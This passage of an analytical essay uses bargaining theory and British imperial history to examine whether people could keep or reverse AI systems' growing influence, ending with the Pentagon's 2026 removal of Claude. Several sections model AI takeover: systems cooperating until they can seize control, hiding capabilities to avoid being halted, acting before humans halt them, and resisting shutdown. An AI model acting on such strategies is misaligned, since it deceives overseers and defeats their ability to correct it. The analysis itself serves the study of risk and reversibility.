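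A dominant party could thus control an office directly and still have to bargain with the technicians who keep the party's computers running, much as Britain still needed Egyptian officials in Egypt. The technicians would have some power over the office even if they had never heard of it, but they could use that power only by shutting down many other things too.

The physical jobs that are hardest to automate won't necessarily be automated last. Cotra expects companies to put enormous effort into automating chip production because they cannot get enough chips. Few companies have as much reason to automate the last few tasks at a remote mine, so miners could keep their bargaining power after chip workers have lost theirs.

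## Could either side make the bargain last as the balance of power shifts?

Britain may have been sincere when it promised in 1801 to defend Awadh. But the treaty also weakened Awadh, which left Britain with fewer reasons to keep that promise.

The bargain faces a *commitment problem* because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The other party may foresee this and prefer to fight, or break off the deal, while it still can. An AI system whose abilities are growing quickly, or a company that owns one, would have the same trouble making credible promises.

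### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

Suppose two parties share 100 a year. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning everything, but the fight would permanently reduce the total to 80 a year. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 40 a year to each side, so both prefer to split the 100 equally. By next year, however, one side's chance of winning will fall to one in eight. Fighting would then be worth an average of only 10 a year to that side, so the stronger side could take 90 and the weaker side would gain nothing by fighting.

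The declining side has to decide this year whether to fight. If it values each year's gains at 0.9 of the previous year's, as in the earlier examples, fighting now is worth 400 in total and a permanent equal split would be worth 500. But if it waits, it gets 50 this year and 10 a year afterwards, which is worth only 140. Even if the rising side handed over all 100 this year, waiting would be worth only 190. So the declining side fights, and both sides end up with less than the equal split would have given them.

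Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that this can happen even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. The declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Before the First World War, Russia might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had every reason to press Austria, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though it did not cause the war by itself.

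The bargain is more likely to last if power shifts slowly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargains break down when power shifts in one step by more than the parties save by not fighting. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, patient rivals will fight over a jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. In the example, the jump is 37.5 points. If the same change took ten years, the declining side could avoid a fight by accepting slightly worse terms each year, but it would still end up with 10.

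Some concessions themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell adds that a small piece of land can matter enormously if it contains a mountain pass. Closing a benefits agency's backup system could be a similar concession. It might save very little money, but afterwards the agency could no longer refuse its supplier's terms.

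### Waiting, hiding and acting early

Because a party that is getting stronger can gain by waiting, an AI system that wanted control might cooperate until it could easily take control directly. Its good behaviour before that point would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do later. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system is only waiting. If a waiting system has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a slip, and a trustworthy one has a 99% chance, a year without a slip should lower their estimate only to about 9.6%.

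Tests of ability could mislead people too. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare and hiding ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, every highly capable system hides its ability, whatever its aims. Even a system that cares about people would do so if it wanted to keep running. A rule that halts AI for ability alone therefore makes tests of ability unreliable, and a system caught hiding its ability need not have bad aims.

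People can also break the bargain first. In Mohseni's model, they halt development when they expect the later deal to leave them worse off than they are now, even if a different later deal would have been better for both sides. Halting would often be sensible because the AI cannot guarantee the better deal. But a system that expects people to halt it has a reason to act before they do. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that commitment problems and information failures are especially likely between people and AI, partly because AI's abilities are hard to measure. These problems worsen each other, because people who cannot tell how close the shift in power is may act much too early or too late.

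Fearon describes one remedy, in which the rising side gives up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. By analogy, an AI system that wanted to avoid a conflict might accept limits on copying itself or on the computers it could use, but people would need a way to check that it was complying.

### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. At present a company may delete or retrain its AI at any time, so a system with different aims has little to lose by rebelling. In their model, people and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore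 does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A contract not to fight would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. An AI would also find it hard to trust a simple right not to be shut down, since people would gain by taking it away. Salib and Goldstein prefer small, ordinary trades, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which courts can enforce one by one. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades a side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

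This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier gains, and say that including one would generally just require more trades. But if each side valued the next trade at 0.9 of the present one, trading forever would be worth only 30. For it to be worth more than 5,000, each side would have to value the next trade at more than 99.94% of the present one. That is possible if the trades are minutes apart, but for an impatient system, adding more trades would not raise the total that far.

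Repeated dealings alone cannot keep the peace either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because the victim gets no next round. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that trade will eventually be worth more than victory. Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AI systems rights early, before the systems are dangerous. People would be giving something up to show that they intend to cooperate.

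While AI systems still needed people, human courts would enforce these rights, and an AI that broke a contract could lose property or future business. Salib and Goldstein would also give AIs duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, so that even a winning AI would lose something it valued.

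The courts could no longer restrain an AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses and needed nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that rights would make no difference if the first such systems were already that powerful. Rights could make things worse if a weaker system used its earnings to become that powerful. They think rights are less likely to do this than to prevent a conflict, but the comparison relies on their assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights.

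Proposals to give AI systems rights differ on whether people should keep an off switch. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and computing resources, arguing that they would take over mainly because people can turn them off. It argues that they would also keep to such a contract to protect themselves from each other. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights could coexist with a procedure for shutting down dangerous systems.

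Keeping the shutdown switch seems wiser, because giving it up would remove one of the few penalties people could impose and would still leave an AI with other motives for a takeover. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that a power-seeking AI would want property that people hold and might try to steal it.

### Would trade stay worthwhile?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more optimistic, and argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. In his view, a very capable AI could earn high wages and buy what it wanted without the risks of a war. AI systems might also protect people's property to protect their own, since more capable successors will one day make each of them obsolete.

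Salib and Goldstein also argue from *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to look after its servers while it did something more valuable.

But this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it could gain by hiring people for work that would otherwise use chips, since people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it might do better by taking the power supply and letting them starve.

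Mohseni replies that what people contribute must be worth at least as much as what they need. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but most of America's horses and mules disappeared. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that did not care about them would agree to leave them that much only if their labour, plus any damage they could do by fighting, was worth more than 10% of its output. If losing their labour would reduce its output by 4% and fighting could reduce it by another 3%, the AI would not agree. As its output grew, the same amount of damage would also become a smaller share of it.

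Economic growth might make it much cheaper to support people. Mohseni accepts this, and that an AI could leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI that was indifferent to people and had a use for every extra resource would still gain by giving them nothing. Barnett's argument is therefore convincing for systems with modest wants but much less so for systems with unlimited ones. One critic, commenting on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's online introduction to his paper, thought that learning to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem.

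Once AI systems no longer needed people, only other AI systems might be strong enough to protect people's property. But those systems could enforce property law among themselves without extending it to people, much as settlers in Australia respected each other's property while taking Aboriginal land.

Mohseni also shows how such protection could collapse. Suppose that systems that treat people fairly leave people 10% of resources, while cheats keep everything and would multiply faster if none were caught. AI monitors catch 40% of cheats and take half of what each one has. The average penalty is 20%, more than the 10% gained by cheating, so fair systems multiply faster. But if half the monitors become cheats and stop catching anyone, the penalty falls to 10% and only cancels the gain. If more monitors become cheats, the penalty is too small to stop cheats from taking over.

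### Paying AI systems that cooperate

People could also make a deal with an AI that has the wrong aims but cannot take over alone. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes promising such systems a large reward once people have worked out how to give AI the right aims, when they would be rich and could more easily check which systems had helped. It also proposes a smaller, immediate reward for any system that admits to having the wrong aims.

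According to the proposal, an AI gains by cooperating if

*C* × *p* > (*T* − *C*) × *q*

where *C* is the value it places on the reward, *T* is the value it places on an AI takeover, *p* is the chance that people win even if it works against them, and *q* is how much its opposition raises the chance that they lose. Suppose *C* is 60, *T* is 100, *p* is 70% and *q* is 5%. The left side is 42 and the right side is 2, so the AI should cooperate. If it wanted as many resources as possible, the reward might be worth only 1 to it. The left side would then be 0.7 and the right side about 5, so it should help with the takeover.

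In this deal, the AI has to trust people, because by the time they owed it the reward, they would no longer need its help and it could do nothing if they refused to pay. According to the proposal, many of the people who made the promise should still be alive then, and the payment should be cheap. It suggests setting money aside now and paying early claims to build a record of honesty. But a different group of people might be in power by then and not want to pay, and if people had lost, nobody would enforce the promise.

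Other AI systems might make rival offers. According to the proposal, a system of about human ability would trust people more than it would trust an unknown future AI, but several stronger systems able to take over together might find it easier to deal with each other. Supporters of deals reply that people can use courts and speak openly, while conspirators who plan to break the law have little reason to trust each other. Sceptics doubt that people would offer a large enough share to systems with unlimited wants. Deals therefore seem worth trying with systems that have modest wants and little power, though the proposal ranks deals far below getting AI's aims right.

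### Keeping human work essential

People could try to keep AI physically dependent on them, for example by requiring human technicians at power stations and chip plants. The technicians could enforce this arrangement without a court, by stopping work. But they would lose this leverage once machines could do their jobs, so somebody would have to stop companies from building those machines. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from getting better at certain tasks that people still do best. A country that kept any such rule could fall behind one that did not.

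People must also act together for a bottleneck to protect them. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same help from several groups, they will undercut each other until none gets more than it would without a deal. The errand workers on RentAHuman already have this problem.

The people at a real bottleneck might also bargain only for themselves. In an example Mohseni calculates, a small group that controls something the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else comes to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

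Bottlenecks can still give people time. Mohseni recommends using it to build ways of binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because terms set later would reflect the AI's greater strength. Like Cotra, Mohseni also wants people to track how much AI still depends on them.

### If the AI does what its owners want

An AI system with no conflicting aims would have no reason to break a bargain for its own benefit, but the people who command it might. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that AI which reliably pursued its controllers' goals would give them unparalleled power, and that plausibly nobody could be trusted with it. In Mohseni's model, the controllers would take the AI's place, and the outcome would depend on how much they cared about everyone else.

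A supplier might promise a benefits agency that caseworkers will always have the final say. The promise is easy to believe while the agency can still switch to another supplier. Once the caseworkers are gone, the supplier could raise its prices or change the rules, and the agency would have to accept. This case is easier than one involving an AI that has escaped human control, because courts can enforce the contract. But if a court ordered the supplier to withdraw its system, benefit payments would stop too.

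The problem is harder for governments, since no court above them can enforce their promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and describes a significant risk that one will attack before its rival succeeds. The leading state could promise to share the benefits, but it would soon be strong enough to break that promise.

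AI might make some promises easier to keep. A government could train a military system to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought suggests, and let outsiders inspect it. But anyone who could alone retrain the system could cancel the promise, so people who did not answer to the same leader would have to share the power to retrain it.

A supplier could make its promises more believable by giving up some of its power over the agency, as Fearon's rising states sometimes did. It could leave a working copy of the system with an independent body and pay to maintain the skills of enough caseworkers to run the office without the system. The agency should ask for these measures before it signs, because it will have much less to bargain with afterwards.

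## Without cheap direct means, does AI influence stay informal and reversible?

A benefits agency might not worry much about hiring an AI supplier that still needs its caseworkers. The supplier could not run the office alone, so it would have to keep the staff willing, and the agency could presumably cancel the contract later. The agency would be assuming that a dominant party without easy means of direct control will keep its influence informal, and that people can reverse informal influence. Either assumption could be true without the other.

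### Empires that annexed at a loss

Britain settled for influence in Latin America, which fits the idea that a party without direct means of control has to keep its intermediaries willing. Darwin, in *Widening The Gap*, finds little evidence that Britain's navy could impose economic change on Argentina, Peru or Brazil, though it could blockade them for a while.

But Britain also annexed places that ministers doubted would repay the cost. By Gallagher and Robinson's account, ministers accepted the scramble for Africa after 1888 as a painful necessity, because other powers were taking territory where British merchants traded. Britain had tried cheaper methods. It declared protectorates, which carried no duty to govern until international law changed after 1885, and it chartered private companies to run new territories at their own expense. These methods did not give British interests enough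 security, and formal rule followed.

Annexing a territory at a loss can make sense. In the earlier example, the intermediary's work was worth 100 a year, the intermediary kept 20, and the switching cost was 50. Now suppose that a rival has an even chance of seizing the territory each year, and that a seizure would cost the empire 200 because the rival could then threaten a neighbouring colony. The bargain with the intermediary is now worth an average of −20 a year. Direct rule that lost 10 a year would be better by 10 a year, or 100 in total, which is twice the switching cost.

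Some annexations happened because officials far from London wanted them. Darwin writes that governors in India before the 1857 mutiny often ignored vetoes on annexation from London and got grudging approval afterwards. Officials in London disliked the governors' wars, which threatened the Indian government's solvency. The governors called the wars necessary for security, but Darwin suspects that military culture and career ambitions may have mattered more.

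After annexation, Britain still governed much of its African territory through chiefs, but a chief who disliked its terms could no longer threaten to sign a treaty with France instead. The high cost of administration delayed direct control, but Britain still made refusal much harder.

An AI supplier could do something similar by selling its system to an agency below cost, on condition that the agency use no other. The supplier would lose money and still need the caseworkers, but it would have shut out a competitor, and the agency could no longer threaten to switch suppliers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards while dependence leaves people fewer ways to intervene. A government might also put AI in charge of a weapons system earlier than it would like because it expects a rival to do so.

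The closest counterparts to the governors in India are local managers and engineers. A ministry might forbid its AI system from paying claims without human approval, and a regional manager with a long backlog might switch off the approvals. If the backlog disappeared, the ministry would probably forgive the manager. A system with aims of its own might have copies in many offices, and one copy could attempt a takeover that the others would consider premature. Letters to India took months, whereas a modern head office can send an order in seconds, so it has a better chance of stopping a subordinate if it notices what the subordinate is doing.

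Poor direct means can also be enough for direct control of an office that has already dismissed its caseworkers.

### Why British influence in Argentina stayed informal

Argentina is a good test of whether people can reverse informal influence, because Britain gained such influence there twice and lost it in very different ways.

In the 1820s, Britain recognised several new Latin American states by signing commercial treaties with them. George Canning, the foreign secretary, wrote in 1824 that Spanish America was free and "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". In Argentina, British influence soon collapsed. British trade enriched the coast while the interior lagged behind, which helped cause a civil war. After an investment crash in 1827 and a revolt by the people of the pampas, General Rosas came to power and ruined the institutions that Canning's policy had relied on.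 Britain intervened several times in the 1840s to reopen trade on the Río de la Plata. Gallagher and Robinson think the attraction of British trade did more to remove Rosas than these interventions did.

British interests in Argentina grew much larger after about 1870, as railways and steamships connected the country to foreign markets. In the 1880s, Argentina's exports doubled and its foreign debt rose sevenfold. Argentines who had grown rich from foreign trade used local politics to protect the conditions that trade needed, so Britain had little reason to interfere. Interfering had also become riskier, because the United States opposed European intervention in the Americas and other powers had begun to take that opposition seriously.

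*Informal Empire in Argentina* (Hopkins, 1994) attributes British power in Argentina largely to credit. Argentina could not raise enough capital at home, and London lent on the understanding that borrowers would honour their debts and treat foreign businesses well. By 1914, foreigners, mainly the British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets other than land. Argentina did about 28% of its foreign trade with Britain in 1913, while Britain did less than 5% of its own with Argentina.

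A financial crisis in 1890 tested this relationship. Two of Argentina's largest banks failed, and the government sold state railways to foreign companies, most of them British, to meet the terms of its debt settlement. In 1892, it looked for other lenders in the United States but found none. Argentina resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year ahead of schedule, and returned to the gold standard in 1899. Some people in Buenos Aires had feared that Britain would intervene formally, but it did not need to. Hopkins describes the British approach as management by "self-policing, not by command".

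### Was it control at all?

Hopkins was replying to Andrew Thompson, who had argued in 1992 that Britain never controlled Argentina's economy. Britain had no monopoly on the country's trade or finance, and American companies moved into its meat-packing industry in 1907. Argentine leaders negotiated the terms of growth, acted in their own interests, and benefited from the relationship.

Hopkins answers that these facts are compatible with British power. Collaborators normally act in their own interests, and an unequal relationship can benefit both sides. He thinks historians should ask whether Britain got what it most wanted, which was safe and profitable lending. By that test, Britain did very well. Losing ground in meat-packing may even have helped, since new export markets brought in money that Argentina could use to pay British lenders.

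Hopkins is right that a mutual benefit can hide a large difference in power, but his test is too easy to pass. If Argentine leaders wanted to repay their debts anyway so that they could borrow again, Britain could have got what it wanted without controlling anyone. The failed search for American loans is better evidence, because it shows that Argentina looked for an alternative to Britain and didn't find one. Hopkins does not go as far as calling Argentina part of an informal empire. He thinks Britain eroded Argentina's sovereignty over finance, but says historians would need to study defence, education and foreign policy before concluding more.

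An agency might renew its AI contract every year because the system is good or because it has no alternative. An observer could tell which only by seeing what happens when the agency looks for another supplier.

Gallagher and Robinson write that British business also turned the cotton-growing South of the United States into a colonial economy, and that British investors hoped to do the same in the Midwest. But the industrial regions won tariffs on imports despite opposition from the regions that relied on British trade. They could do this because many Americans had both political power and a livelihood that did not depend on Britain. By analogy, a country may find it easier to limit AI if many of its influential people do not earn their living from AI.

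### How British influence in Argentina ended

The relationship began to fail when the world slump of 1930 cut the prices of Argentina's exports. López's *Ganancias y pérdidas de los inversores británicos* (2016) describes the effect on the British-owned railways, which had attracted more than half of Britain's investment in the country. Freight on the broad-gauge lines fell from 36 million tonnes in 1928 to just over 29 million in 1934, and trucks gradually took the most profitable loads. The companies had to meet their debts in pounds from earnings in pesos, and by 1933 a pound cost at least 17 pesos, up from about 11 before the crisis. The railways' overall return on capital fell from 4% in 1929 to 1.5% in 1933.

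Argentine nationalists blamed the country's troubles on its ties with Britain, which made it politically impossible for a government to help the British railway companies. By 1937, the companies' directors, British diplomats and some senior Argentine officials all wanted the state to buy the railways. According to the University of Texas Press summary of a book by the historian Winthrop Wright, British interests decided to sell between 1932 and 1938, long before Juan Perón came to power. But many nationalists who wanted state railways denounced any negotiations with the owners as a betrayal, and the Second World War then delayed a deal further.

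The war also gave Argentina a way to pay. Britain kept buying Argentine food but could export little in return, so by 1946 it owed Argentina about £120 million. Under terms published by the UK Government (1946), Argentina could freely use only £5 million of this a year for four years, plus more if it ran a deficit with countries that used sterling. Exchanging the debt for railways therefore suited both governments. Argentina bought the lines in 1948 for £150 million, and investors lost nearly £100 million of the face value of their securities.

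Argentina ended this influence, but only 18 years after the slump and 11 years after both sides began to favour a sale. By then, Britain was poorer and had less reason to stay. An AI supplier might likewise be glad to leave an agency that had stopped being profitable. But AI systems are getting stronger, so waiting for the dominant party to weaken looks like a poor plan. If Cotra is right that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, people may have much less time than Argentina had.

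### Formal rule is not always harder to reverse

It seems natural to expect formal rule to be harder to undo than informal influence, but British history includes examples of every combination:

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal influence** | Argentina in the 1820s: Rosas came to power and ruined Canning's arrangements within a few years | Argentina from the 1870s: British influence survived until a slump, a world war and a £150 million purchase |
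| **Formal rule or occupation** | The Transvaal, 1877–1881: Britain annexed this Boer republic and withdrew four years later | Egypt, 1882–1956: Britain planned a brief occupation, but its last soldiers left 74 years later |

These four cases suggest that reversal was easier where people could manage without Britain, though they cannot show how common each combination is. The people of the pampas had gained little from British trade, and the Boers had governed themselves for 25 years and had their own armed men. By contrast, Argentina in the 1890s had no other lenders, and in Egypt the British invasion had crushed much of the state that might have taken over.

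Reversal also depended on how much Britain wanted to stay. After gold was discovered in the Transvaal, Britain fought a much larger war there, starting in 1899, and annexed it again.

### What people would need to reverse AI influence

For a benefits agency to end its dependence on an AI system, it would need:

- people who notice how much influence the system has gained;
- staff who can still decide claims, or could relearn how to do it quickly enough;
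- a substitute for whatever the staff cannot do, such as another AI system;
- somebody with the authority to order the change and make others comply;
- coordination with other users, if no agency could afford to leave alone.

Having most of these may not be enough. For example, suppose 20 agencies use the same system, and a substitute would cost 100 to build and be worth 10 to each of them. It would be worth 200 to them in total, but no agency would build it by itself.

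Reversal can be quick when a substitute for the AI already exists. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 without stopping traffic, because there were still plenty of human drivers.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US military was much slower to remove Claude in 2026, although it had most of what it needed to do so. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in a $200 million pilot programme, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026). Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs to help the military sort and analyse intelligence.

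In mid-February, during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, an official said that dropping the company would require "an orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military used Claude in the war after the order.

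Some contractors reacted within days. An investor said ten of his firm's portfolio companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). By April, generals were calling small AI companies that might offer alternatives (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

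The Pentagon took longer to move its own systems off Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order. Claude was still in active use the week before, according to BBC sources cited in hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

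The Pentagon had missed its deadline by more than a month. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says nobody explained the delay, but 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Vincent gives no cost for the change. The $200 million was the size of the original programme, so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing Claude.

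The conditions for withdrawing Claude were unusually good. The dispute was public, so nobody had to uncover hidden influence. The order came from the president, and the Pentagon could impose it on its contractors. Google, OpenAI and xAI offered substitutes, and Michael said some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic fought the government in court, but there is no sign that Claude did anything to prevent its removal. Even so, the military apparently used Claude in a war that began after the decision to remove it.

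The Pentagon was the dominant party in its dispute with Anthropic. A benefits agency would have less money and less power over its suppliers, so the Pentagon's withdrawal is weak evidence that a dependent office could also withdraw.

The Pentagon also did not return the work to people. The military became less dependent on one supplier, but some of its managers were encouraging staff to rely more on AI. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect AI to an inbox.

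An office that wanted to stop using AI altogether would need staff who still had the skills to work without it, and the Pentagon case did not test this. Users might also not want to give up a model, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed.

### When would a loss of influence be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic means of getting it back. Neither depending on AI nor handing over control for a limited time is enough. People can keep meaningful influence without supervising everything an AI system does, as long as they can change its goals and the rules that govern it.

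The paper distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. In 1900, Argentina had little influence over its borrowing terms, but its government could still buy the railways one day. A benefits agency could be in the opposite position, with plenty of influence now but poor prospects of recovering it later. Its caseworkers might overrule their AI system every day while the agency closed its training course and let its last alternative supplier go out of business.

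This test rightly allows for kinds of dependence that can be reversed, but it is hard to apply in advance. Nobody in Argentina in 1900 could have foreseen that a slump and a war would help the country buy out its foreign investors. Similarly lucky events might free people who now seem hopelessly dependent on AI. Or a system that people expected to replace could gain the means of coercion and stop them.

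The test also misses losses that are reversed too late to help the people who suffer them. The occupation of Egypt eventually ended, but few people who were adults when it began were still alive by then.

An agency can check whether its means of recovery are getting weaker without knowing whether a loss would be permanent. Once a year, it could turn off the AI system for a day and count how many claims its staff decided. It could also invite bids from other suppliers to see whether any could take over, and how soon. If the staff decided fewer claims every year and the bidders needed longer to take over, the agency would be losing its ability to leave its supplier, even if that supplier had never refused a request.
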